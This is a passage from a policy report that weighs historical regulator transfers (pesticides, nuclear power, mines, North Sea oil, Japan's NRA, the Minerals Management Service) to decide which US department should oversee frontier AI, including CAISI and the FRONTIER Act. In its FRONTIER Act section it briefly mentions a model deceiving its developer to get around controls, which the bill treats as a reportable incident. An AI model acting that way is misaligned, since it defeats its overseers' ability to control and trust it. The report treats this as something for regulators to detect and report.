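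Outside pressure also changed the plants. The AEC refused to regulate the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers, arguing that the law covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. But it also opposed bills to give it that power unless coal and oil plants faced the same rules, because it feared that nuclear power would become less competitive. By 1971 most new plants planned for inland waterways included cooling systems anyway, because utilities had found that lawsuits, delays and public anger cost them more than the equipment did.

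The number of refusals after 1975 would not settle the question either, because utilities ordered very few reactors after 1974 and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island soon led to new requirements. The American nuclear case is good evidence that a dual mandate can distort an agency's budget and its honesty, but weak evidence that separation made the regulator stricter.

### American mines: fewer deaths and a new law

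The Department of the Interior regulated mine safety through its Bureau of Mines, which also researched ways to extract minerals. Other parts of the department leased federal land to mining companies. In 1973, Interior moved enforcement from the bureau to a new agency within the department. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 then moved that agency to the Department of Labor, whose main concern is workers, and renamed it the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA).

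Mine disasters prompted the Act. In 1972, a fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho killed 91 people. In March 1976, two explosions hit the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky, and the second killed 11 people, including three mine inspectors, according to Mining Monthly's *Life saving law*.

Deaths in American mines fell from 272 in 1977 to 86 in 2000, which MSHA describes as a sharp drop under the Act. MSHA also reports 242 deaths in 1978, its first year under the new law, and 34 in 2025. A national coal strike kept many miners at home for almost the first three months of 1978, which may explain part of that year's 11% fall. From 1977 to 2000, deaths fell by an average of about 5% a year, which is gradual if the cause was a single change of department. The total also drops when companies employ fewer miners or dig from the surface instead of underground, and American coal companies did both over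 those decades.

The new law is a strong rival explanation. The 1966 law for metal and other non-coal mines required one inspection a year for underground mines, according to MSHA. The 1977 Act required four. It also gave miners more rights, protected them better against retaliation for using those rights, and created an independent commission to review disputes.

Coal mines would be a better test than the total for all mines. Their enforcement provisions stayed similar to those of the 1969 coal law, and existing orders remained in force after the transfer, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 30, §961*. If deaths per coal miner fell faster after 1978 than before, the new department would deserve some of the credit, but if only the metal mines improved, the extra inspections would be a better explanation. The totals can't separate these explanations. They also measure safety, which may improve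 without any change in how readily the regulator closes a mine or fines its owner.

### British offshore oil: everything changed at once

Britain's Department of Energy oversaw both oil production and safety in the North Sea, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to the industry news site Energy Voice. In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations in his November 1990 report, including moving offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen sharply criticized the department's safety inspectors.

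The inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, and the courts had convicted its operator, Occidental, over some of them, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Cullen complained that the system put too little emphasis on how Occidental managed safety.

The inspectorate was also badly understaffed. In Hansard's *North Sea safety*, the Labour politician Gavin Strang said that half of the inspectors' posts were vacant at the time of the disaster, and more than a third at the start of 1990. The department might have left posts empty because it cared mainly about oil production, but it might also have struggled to hire engineers whom oil companies could pay more. A frontier AI regulator would have the same trouble competing with AI companies for staff, whichever department housed it.

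The transfer took place in April 1991. The HSE's offshore division began with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later, and planned to reach about 400 by April 1994, according to Barrell (1992). Parliament passed an Offshore Safety Act in March 1992. New regulations that year required each operator to submit a safety case, a document showing that it had identified and controlled the major dangers on its installation. The HSE had to accept the safety case before the installation could operate. Companies finished implementing the system in November 1995, according to *U.K. offshore safety regime raises new challenges*.

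Moving the burden of proof to the companies made regulation much stricter. The Department of Energy might have been just as strict with the same law, the same budget and the memory of 167 deaths. Cullen's own view seems to have been moderate, since a minister's account in Hansard (1991) says he chose the HSE "on balance". The oil companies hoped for a prompt transfer, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990). They may not have expected the HSE to be much harsher, or they may have wanted to restore public confidence and end the uncertainty.

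Moving offshore safety to the HSE may have mattered most because its staff already knew how to judge safety reports. The HSE required similar ones from the most hazardous chemical plants on land. The move's effect on accidents is harder to trace. The HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* acknowledges that several factors were at work, including measures the industry took on its own after Piper Alpha.

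### Japanese nuclear power: strict after the shock had faded

Japan's old regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The government replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The legislation that created the NRA also allowed it to apply new standards to existing reactors. As in Britain, safety regulation left the promoting ministry after a disaster, and a new statute accompanied the move.

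Before the accident, Japan had 54 commercial reactors. It now has 33, and 15 of them had restarted by September 2026, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). The number of restarts makes the NRA look stricter than it is, because more reactors have passed its review than have restarted. In 2025, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido became the 18th to pass, according to World Nuclear News' *Tomari 3 meets safety requirements, regulator concludes*. Utilities also wait for the local governor's approval before restarting a reactor.

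The NRA has formally refused only one reactor, Tsuruga 2, but that count understates its strictness because it excludes reactors that owners gave up and applications they withdrew. Owners have given up 21 reactors since the accident. Ten were at the two Fukushima plants, and some of the others would have needed expensive upgrades to pass. In September 2026, Chubu Electric Power withdrew its application to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant after it emerged that the company had falsified earthquake data.

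The length of the NRA's reviews is a better measure of its strictness. Tomari 3's owner waited 12 years for approval, and Tsuruga 2's owner waited nine years before being refused. The NRA's June 2013 standards forbid reactor buildings above an active fault. According to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024), the NRA's experts concluded in 2013 and again in 2015 that there was an active fault under Tsuruga 2, which the owner disputed.

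The NRA's refusal on November 13, 2024 was the first time it had failed to clear a reactor under its 2013 standards, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body. By then, the government was trying to speed up restarts, and ABC News described the decision as a setback. The refusal helps to distinguish the effect of moving safety regulation to a new agency from the effect of the Fukushima accident. If fear after the accident had been the only reason for the NRA's strictness, the agency should have become more lenient as time passed and the government's priorities changed.

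There was a more lasting cause, which could have been the NRA's independence or the 2013 rule on faults. The two are hard to separate because the NRA wrote the rule. An agency inside the economy ministry might have applied the same rule, but its superiors would have had a reason to hope it found the evidence about the fault inconclusive.

Long reviews were also costly. In January 2026, Tokyo's power company was charging at least 10% more than two western utilities that had restarted more reactors, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026). Hokkaido's utility plans to cut household bills by 11% if the Tomari 3 reactor restarts. How much of the delay was excessive depends on what the reviews found. Suspicion was justified at Hamaoka. The NRA announced in July 2026 that the plant's operator had tried to cover up evidence after the investigation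 began.

### How much of the change came from the move

| | New statute | More money or staff | Disaster beforehand | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticides, 1970 | Almost two years after the move | Laboratories remained short of staff and space | None | Prosecution referrals rose from none in fiscal 1959–68 to 39 in fiscal 1972; almost all uses of DDT ended |
| US nuclear, 1975 | Split the agency but kept the old licensing law | Unclear | None, but a controversy over cooling tests | Much lower radiation targets, which the old agency had proposed |
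| US mines, 1978 | With the move | Unclear | Sunshine and Scotia | Deaths fell from 272 in 1977 to 242 in 1978 and 86 in 2000 |
| British offshore oil, 1991 | Within a year of the move | Staff more than doubled in a year | Piper Alpha | Operators had to prove their installations safe |
| Japanese nuclear, 2012 | With the move | Unclear | Fukushima | 18 reactors passed and one refused, after reviews lasting up to 12 years |

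The mining, British and Japanese cases are a biased sample, because governments moved those regulators after disasters. Suppose 100 industries each have a 10% chance of a major disaster every year. In the first year, about ten have one, and governments move those ten regulators to new departments. In the second year, about one of those ten industries has another disaster. Disasters in those industries have fallen by about 90%, even though the moves achieved nothing. A long, steady trend in deaths is less vulnerable to this mistake than a change in deaths from rare disasters, but other changes during the same period could also explain it.

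Counts of prosecutions and refusals have a different weakness, which is that they don't separate the effect of moving a regulator from the effect of changing its leaders. A government that moves a regulator usually wants it to be stricter, and can choose leaders who agree. The EPA was a new agency, but it also had a new leader in Ruckelshaus. New leaders and staff revived the Federal Trade Commission after 1969 without a move. A determined secretary of agriculture might have achieved some of the EPA's strictness within his own department, although he would have had to resist the farmers and the congressional committees that spoke for them.

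A list of transfers also leaves out promotional agencies that did their safety work well enough that nobody moved it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, had a duty to promote flying until Congress changed its mandate in 1996. Comparing agencies that lost their safety work with similar ones that kept it would be more informative than comparing safety regulation before and after each transfer.

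The five cases support a modest version of the claim. Moving safety work out of an agency that promotes the industry probably makes regulation stricter on the harms the new agency prioritizes, especially if its new leaders want to act. The pesticide case is the best evidence for this, and the Japanese case provides some evidence that the effect can last. Neither case shows how large the effect would be without new leaders.

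A government that chose its frontier AI regulator before any disaster would be in a position more like that of the United States with pesticides in 1970 than that of Britain after Piper Alpha. It should expect the choice of department to matter less than the British and Japanese figures suggest, unless it also changed the law and paid for more staff.

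## When separation helped little or cost too much

Five transfers are too few to show whether agencies that combine regulation with other work usually perform badly. In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan compared 144 US federal agencies and found that those with both jobs performed worse on average. He still concluded that one agency with both jobs can be better than two agencies with one each.

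### Scores for almost the whole government

From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office graded nearly every federal program on its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which ran from 0 to 100 and measured how fully a program had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programs to the agencies that ran them and averaged each agency's scores, giving larger programs more weight. He classed an agency as combined if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one other kind, such as grants, research or direct services.

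| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 |

Combined agencies therefore scored 24% below pure regulators and 15% below agencies that did not regulate. A review of Carrigan's later book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the gaps as 32% and 17%. Those figures correctly measure how much higher the other two groups scored than combined agencies, but they overstate how much lower the combined agencies scored.

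The comparison with pure regulators rests on only 11 agencies, so Carrigan's main test groups pure regulators with non-regulators. Combined agencies scored about 9 points below that larger group. A gap this large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time if the two groups performed alike.

Carrigan then controlled for each agency's funding and for its political leaning, which he took from a survey of experts. In a second version he replaced political leaning with the agency's department, so that he was comparing agencies under the same secretary. The gap was about 9.5 points both times. Political leaning also mattered a great deal. President George W. Bush's budget office did the grading, and an agency that was more conservative than another by about the difference between the Labor and Interior departments tended to score 11 points higher. Carrigan's first version corrects for that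 tilt, but the tilt is still a reason to be wary of the scores.

The study's scores are also only indirect evidence of how much safety agencies demand, because they measure how well agencies meet their own goals. A regulator that aims to answer 90% of applications within a year can score well by approving them carelessly, while one that inspects every site and fines every offender can score badly if its goal is to eliminate fatal accidents.

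Carrigan found that combined agencies' regulatory programs scored almost the same as their other programs, with averages of 49.0 and 48.2. This counts against the usual complaint that agencies with dual mandates neglect safety to promote an industry, because such neglect should have lowered the regulatory scores. It does not rule out neglect, since an agency that cared little about safety could set itself easy safety goals and meet them. But the result suggests that combined agencies have some difficulty that affects all their work.

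Carrigan first suspected that confusion among staff explained the gap in scores. In federal surveys from 2006 and 2008, about 29% of staff at combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% in each of the other groups. That difference accounted for only about a seventh of the gap. Combining different kinds of work was not enough to explain the gap either. For instance, agencies that mixed research with other programs scored no worse than those that did not.

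Carrigan suspects that much of the remaining gap comes from the work itself. Legislatures sometimes give two jobs to one agency because each job depends on the other, and such work is hard to do well under any arrangement. Splitting the agency would not remove that difficulty, and it would put jobs that depend on each other in separate agencies. So although combined agencies score worse on average, the scores can't show what would happen if a government split one up.

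### Why combining can still be better

Two goals can conflict even when the tasks that serve them help each other. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017), which grew out of the dissertation, centers on this distinction. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, both sets interest rates and supervises banks. In 2010 its defenders told Congress that examining banks gave it information it needed to set rates and to decide when to lend in a crisis. Its critics replied that it might set rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own failures as a supervisor. Both could be right, because giving one agency both jobs creates the shared information and the temptation.

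As a compromise, Congress left bank supervision at the Federal Reserve but created a vice chair responsible for it. Congress also moved consumer protection to a new bureau whose decisions the Federal Reserve's board could not review.

Carrigan gives three further reasons for caution about separation. An agency can keep conflicting jobs apart internally by assigning them to different staff and managers. Politicians and the public also influence which job comes first, and they can do so wherever the regulator is housed. And an agency with several missions may cope better when circumstances change and the missions affect each other in unexpected ways.

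### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig, which BP was leasing, caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. Many commentators blamed the spill on the agency's combination of jobs, and Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced on May 19 that he would break it up.

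Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS in 1982 to fix problems with an earlier separation of duties. The Bureau of Land Management had run the offshore lease sales, while the Geological Survey supervised the leases and collected the royalties. Applications piled up between the two agencies. A commission found that weak accounting and oil theft were costing the government several hundred million dollars a year, and a House committee complained of neglect, duplication and turf wars.

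The agency's revenue staff worked mainly near Denver, and its offshore staff mainly in Louisiana. In 2008, Colorado still had 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff, while Louisiana had 0.4%. Colorado had 5% of the engineers and investigators, and Louisiana had 69%. The two sides' computer systems were only partly linked. When an oil company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff did not tell the revenue staff, who might not discover for years that the company had paid the wrong amount.

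A drilling inspector in Louisiana therefore had little reason to think about royalties. If anything, the offshore staff were making the revenue staff's job harder. Congress also seems to have seen revenue collection as the weaker side. From 1986 through 2009, its auditors at GAO wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and seven mainly about offshore management.

Critics also pointed out that the MMS could pay part of its offshore budget from the rent on leases. Carrigan replies that the rent came only from leases that were not yet producing oil, so a quick drilling permit would tend to end the payments. Congress also fixed the amount in advance. The arrangement may have given the agency a reason to sell leases, but it gave little reason to be lenient with working rigs.

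The budgets do show one drawback of combining the two functions. Between 1983 and 2002, Congress raised the revenue staff's budget by almost 50% after inflation. Over the 15 years to 1997, it cut the offshore budget by 38%, including a 24% cut to the safety program. Carrigan reads this as evidence that the two sides were rivals rather than partners in maximizing revenue. But it also suggests that scandals over royalties drew money away from safety. A separate safety agency might have kept more of its budget, although opponents could also have cut that budget more easily.

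The gift scandals fit Carrigan's account only in part. In a 2011 seminar reported by The Regulatory Review, he argued that the worst misconduct was in the revenue unit, where some staff accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But investigators also found that safety staff at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from the companies they inspected. Many of the inspectors had worked for those companies and had grown up in the same towns, and moving the revenue staff to another agency would not have changed that.

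### Leasing, safety and what politicians wanted

Leasing and safety, by contrast, were not separated. Watt had put them together so that their staff would cooperate, and they did, often using the same environmental studies. The complaint about a dual mandate is strongest here. Some MMS scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks from drilling. Those managers also had leases to sell, much as the leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission had a new reactor to promote.

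Carrigan argues that the managers were doing what elected politicians asked. From 1982 through 1993, MMS officials testified at 21 congressional hearings on offshore regulation. From 1998 through 2009, they testified at 14 hearings on leasing and none on offshore regulation. In 1995 Congress suspended royalties on many new deepwater leases. Over the next five years, the average water depth at the Gulf's producing oil wells increased by almost 18 feet a month, compared with less than four feet a month before. In 2006 Congress gave the agency a year to offer leases on 8.3 million acres, most of which had been off limits.

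Presidents of both parties supported offshore drilling. George W. Bush opened most of the remaining seabed to it in 2008, and Barack Obama said less than three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon fire that modern rigs generally do not cause spills. Voters had moved in the same direction. In 1991, people who told Gallup pollsters that the environment mattered more than economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by almost four to one. By early 2010 they were a minority.

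Before the 2010 accident, the recent record seemed to justify this confidence. Offshore operations spilled almost 380,000 barrels from 1965 through 1970, but only about 10,000 from 1992 through 1997. The accident released roughly 490 times the 1992–1997 total. Carrigan acknowledges that a low count of ordinary spills can hide the danger of an extreme one.

Carrigan's evidence on politics persuasively explains why the MMS favored drilling, and it makes it unlikely that a separate safety bureau under the same president and Congress would have been very strict. But it does not show that the bureau would have behaved exactly as the MMS did. Its head would have had no leases to sell and could have taken the scientists' warnings to Congress. Carrigan makes a good case that revenue collection did little harm to safety, but his case about leasing is weaker.

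### After the breakup

The breakup shows how closely the jobs were connected. The revenue office began work in October 2010, less than five months after Salazar's announcement, because its staff could move almost unchanged. Interior needed another year to separate the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Interior warned Congress that the two would still have to coordinate closely.

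Separation did not quickly produce a capable regulator. In February 2016, more than four years after the safety bureau began work, GAO reported that the bureau's restructuring had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement.

Separation also did not remove political pressure. The bureau issued stricter rules on preventing blowouts in 2016 under President Obama, relaxed parts of them in 2019 under President Trump, and tightened some again in 2023 under President Biden. It was not responsible for selling leases in any of those years. An office inside a department follows the president's priorities even when safety is its only job, as Carrigan's argument would predict. Still, the 2016 rules may have been easier to write in a bureau whose staff worked only on safety.

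### The cost of a safety-only mission

Critics make the opposite complaint about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, it made the NRC responsible for safety and security but gave it no duty to help nuclear power grow. The approval formula predicts a low cut-off for such a regulator, which is blamed for accidents but gets little credit for electricity.

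President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard to the cost of doing so. It says that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation.

Those figures make the NRC look stricter than it was. They count reactors by when they received permission to build, so they leave out dozens that utilities had started building under the old commission and the NRC later allowed to operate. They also reflect the collapse in orders after 1974, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and building costs rose. The requirements that followed Three Mile Island forced some companies to redo work on half-built plants, but a regulator with a dual mandate would probably have added requirements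 after the accident too.

A second wave of applications is a better test because it came long after the accident, from companies that wanted to build. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but their owners finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC reviewed the Vogtle application in just under four years. Construction then took more than 11 years and cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, the owners of two more licensed reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

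The NRC licensed 12 reactors that nobody finished, so they do not count as false refusals. Cost, cheap natural gas and weak demand are better explanations. But the NRC may still have contributed, because a four-year review is expensive and a regulator can raise construction costs by demanding design changes. Some companies may never have applied because they expected both. The record supports the claim that the NRC was slow, but not that it alone stopped reactors from being built.

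Congress changed the commission's mission before the executive order did. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 kept the duty to protect the public, but required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commission adopted a new statement in January 2025 that describes its work as enabling the safe use of nuclear technology. The change did not give the NRC a duty to make the industry grow. In the formula, it gave more weight to a reactor's benefits without reducing the weight on harm.

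Executive Order 14300 went further, calling for final decisions on new reactors within 18 months and a rewrite of the NRC's rules by November 2026. It also directed the commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. In June 2025 the president dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, although the NRC is an independent agency. As with the offshore safety bureau, a mission limited to safety did not prevent the White House from intervening.

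Reviews did get faster. In May 2025 the NRC approved an enlarged version of NuScale's small reactor, less than two years after accepting the application. Its safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, finished that December, took about 18 months instead of the scheduled 27. But both reviews had begun before the ADVANCE Act passed, so the new mission can explain only part of the speedup. A faster review also doesn't show whether the reviewers caught every serious fault, which may not become clear until the reactors have run for years.

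### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The offshore and nuclear cases suggest that a government should consider regulatory tasks before goals. It makes sense to combine two tasks in one agency when they need the same information at the same time, when managers can keep the conflicting parts separate, and when a split would leave the regulator exposed to the same political pressure. Separate agencies make sense when the tasks rarely overlap but the goals conflict, especially when officials responsible for promoting the industry can cut the safety budget or suppress test results.

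Some tasks in frontier AI regulation clearly belong together. The people who test models, receive incident reports and decide on halt orders need to understand the same system, and they may have only days to do it. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, appears to have had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's models, even though the officials who made it were in the same department. Putting testing and enforcement in separate agencies would probably make that problem worse. It is mildly reassuring that Carrigan found no sign that adding a research program lowers an agency's performance.

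By contrast, different agencies could handle promotion and regulation with little loss of coordination. An official who persuades foreign governments to buy American AI, or helps a company find land for a data center, does not need to know about a hole in Larkspur's filter. Nor does an official deciding whether to halt Larkspur's model need to know how many customers the company might win abroad, beyond what the legal test of benefits requires. These tasks have about as little in common as royalty collection and rig inspection did, and their goals conflict more directly.

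Access to models is a harder case. A testing center without regulatory powers can offer developers useful findings in return for an early look at a model, and developers may be more open with it than with a body that can fine them. To keep this exchange, a government could put voluntary testing and enforcement in separate units of one agency, with clear rules about what information passes between them. The MMS could keep its accountants and engineers apart because they had different skills and worked in different states. But few people can evaluate a frontier model, so an AI agency might need the same staff in both units.

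Political pressure weakens the case for relying on separation alone. A new safety office answering to the president would be open to the same interference as CAISSI and the offshore safety bureau. Separation would still prevent the narrower problem of one manager having to meet an investment target and also decide whether to release an alarming test result.

Delays like the NRC's would matter more for frontier AI than they did for nuclear power. Reactor companies often had their own reasons not to build, so a slow regulator was only one of several obstacles. Frontier AI developers are eager to release new models, and they do so within months of one another. If a regulator took four years to review a model, as the NRC did with Vogtle, newer models would have replaced it long before the decision, and the delay would amount to a refusal. A safety-only regulator for frontier AI would therefore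 need its superiors to treat unnecessary delay as a failure from the start.

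## Comparing the existing US departments and agencies

A government that wants to regulate frontier AI quickly could give the job to an agency that already has staff, lawyers and a budget. Each US candidate also has an older mission, which its officials and allies in Congress would still care about. The main candidates are the Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, the security and intelligence agencies, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Commerce has a head start because it already tests models and controls exports, and the leading bill in Congress would put the new regulator there.

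### Commerce and its testing center

Commerce's stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the testing center to another department because that mission could conflict with safety. The center has had three names, and over that time it has moved closer to Commerce's mission.

The Biden administration founded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It kept the task of testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to serve as the industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American AI. Resisting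 foreign rules on behalf of American companies is a form of promotion, so CAISI now had a dual mandate of sorts, though Congress had not written it.

In May 2026, NIST dropped the word "safety" from the name of a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organizations that advises it on measuring AI. Its deputy director spoke of encouraging innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, but one of the consortium's six task groups still covers chemical and biological security.

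The testing continued. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could find out what the underlying models could do. Few outsiders get that kind of access. Later that month, Commerce removed the part of its website that described the agreements, without giving a reason.

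The center then lost its leaders. Collin Burns, who was director for four days in April, had to leave because the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in President Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher, left at about the same time. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent head in November.

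Raman's two jobs could conflict. In August, NIST (2026) joined the Genesis Mission, a national program to accelerate AI innovation, so Raman is responsible for both the center's findings and NIST's part in that program. Leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, though nobody has reported Raman cutting safety work to accelerate innovation.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its model assessments. On October 28, however, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark produced through a partnership with the center, which by then had its current name, CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. But a benchmark is only a test, and without the center's own assessments, outsiders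 can't judge whether an official had good evidence for stopping or allowing a model.

The evidence that the White House controls the center is thin. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. If the former officials are right, the change was easy to make because no statute establishes the center or specifies whom it reports to.

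Published comparisons of the American center's budget with that of Britain's AI Security Institute use different figures for the center. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer puts it at $15 million for 2026, and the British budget at almost six times that. Both imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million. Congress provides the center with $10 million a year, and a federal technology fund has lent it another $10 million to spend over two years, which adds $5 million to this year's total. The lower figure is the better guide to what the center can count on, because the loan will run out. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

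A bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it in late June. The bill would authorize $20 million, which is about a quarter of Britain's spending but the most the committee could offer under a ceiling set by House appropriators. It would also require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

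### The office in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first planned to make the center the overseer. Their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on June 4, would have authorized $100 million a year for the center and let it pay technical experts more than usual civil-service rates. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Obernolte's office, describes a center in the Commerce Department with a director appointed by the Secretary.

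Seven weeks later, the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which does not mention the center. It gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill authorizes no money for the office, provides no special pay and allows only limited fees. The testers would stay in NIST, while the under secretary, who would write the rules and license the private assessors, would start with no staff and a 180-day deadline. Testing and enforcement would be in the same department but in separate organizations, roughly the arrangement that left the testers with so little influence in June.

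The Secretary of Commerce alone would choose this under secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. That would fill the post faster, but senators would have no hearing at which to ask a nominee how much evidence of safety is enough. It would also make the regulator wholly dependent on a secretary whose main job is economic growth.

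The Under Secretary would have considerable powers despite the weak office. They would see unredacted versions of the safety documents that companies publish with redactions, and the Secretary would have to consult them before ordering a halt. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines reportable incidents to include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a designed test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The summary describes the rulemaking power as narrow, which would limit a zealous Under Secretary as well as a lax one.

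In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction, but said it had flaws he would like to see fixed. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that employees could report incidents to the Under Secretary confidentially, but the bill dropped the earlier draft's protection against losing their jobs for it. This is a flaw because a regulator without its own testers would need employees' reports more than most regulators would.

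Trahan has since changed the bill. On November 19 she announced a section-by-section summary of the new version, with the full text to follow, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The November version would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

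All of the reported changes would leave the job with Commerce, but the one on state law makes the choice of department less risky. Under the July text, a lenient Under Secretary would have left the country with lenient rules in those three areas. The November text would let a state that thought Commerce too lenient keep its own stricter rules. This protects only against leniency, since states could not undo excessive caution at Commerce.

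### Energy and the national laboratories

The Energy Department has the weapons experts and secure facilities needed to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its national laboratories design American nuclear weapons, do classified work on other threats and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Contractors operate all but one of the 17 laboratories, so most of their scientists are not on civil-service pay scales. That would help a regulator that had to compete with AI companies for staff.

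In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed using this expertise. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create an evaluation program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

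The bill is weaker than an approval regime, because developers would have to take part in the program before releasing a model but could still release one that did badly. The results would inform Congress, since Energy would have to propose a permanent system of oversight within about a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The program is a sensible way to learn which tests predict harm before giving anyone the power to refuse a model, though it would offer little protection if a dangerous model appeared in the meantime.

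The Department of Energy also has strong reasons to promote AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, offers federal land for data centers, and has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. It also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power. A frontier AI regulator inside the department would report to the same secretary as the nuclear weapons program and the campaign to speed up AI. Until 1975, the commission's safety staff similarly worked under the same leadership as the weapons program and the staff promoting nuclear power.

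The Department of Energy would probably be strict about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because its scientists know the danger and would be ashamed to miss it. It would find it harder to refuse a model that promised to speed up its own laboratories' research, and no part of the department has much reason to look for fraud. It can also contribute its knowledge without being the lead regulator, because CAISI already draws evaluators from across government and can test models in classified settings.

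### Security and intelligence agencies

In autumn 2026, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also a member. According to the Associated Press, Trump said the force would keep the United States dominant in AI development. He has separately asked his science and technology council for a report on AI's risks.

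A mission of dominance is fairly close to a mission of promotion. An agency that has to protect an American lead in AI would see a delayed release as a threat to that lead, so it would give a lot of weight to the benefits of releasing a model, even while it worried about theft and foreign attacks. It might put few limits on what American companies released at home but be very strict about who could download a model.

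Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the appointments make model safety a national-security matter, handled with executive discretion and secrecy, and overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. An intelligence director could know that a hostile state was using a model and be unable to say so in public. A decision based on that knowledge would be hard to contest, both for developers who disagreed with it and for a congressional committee that suspected the force of being too lenient.

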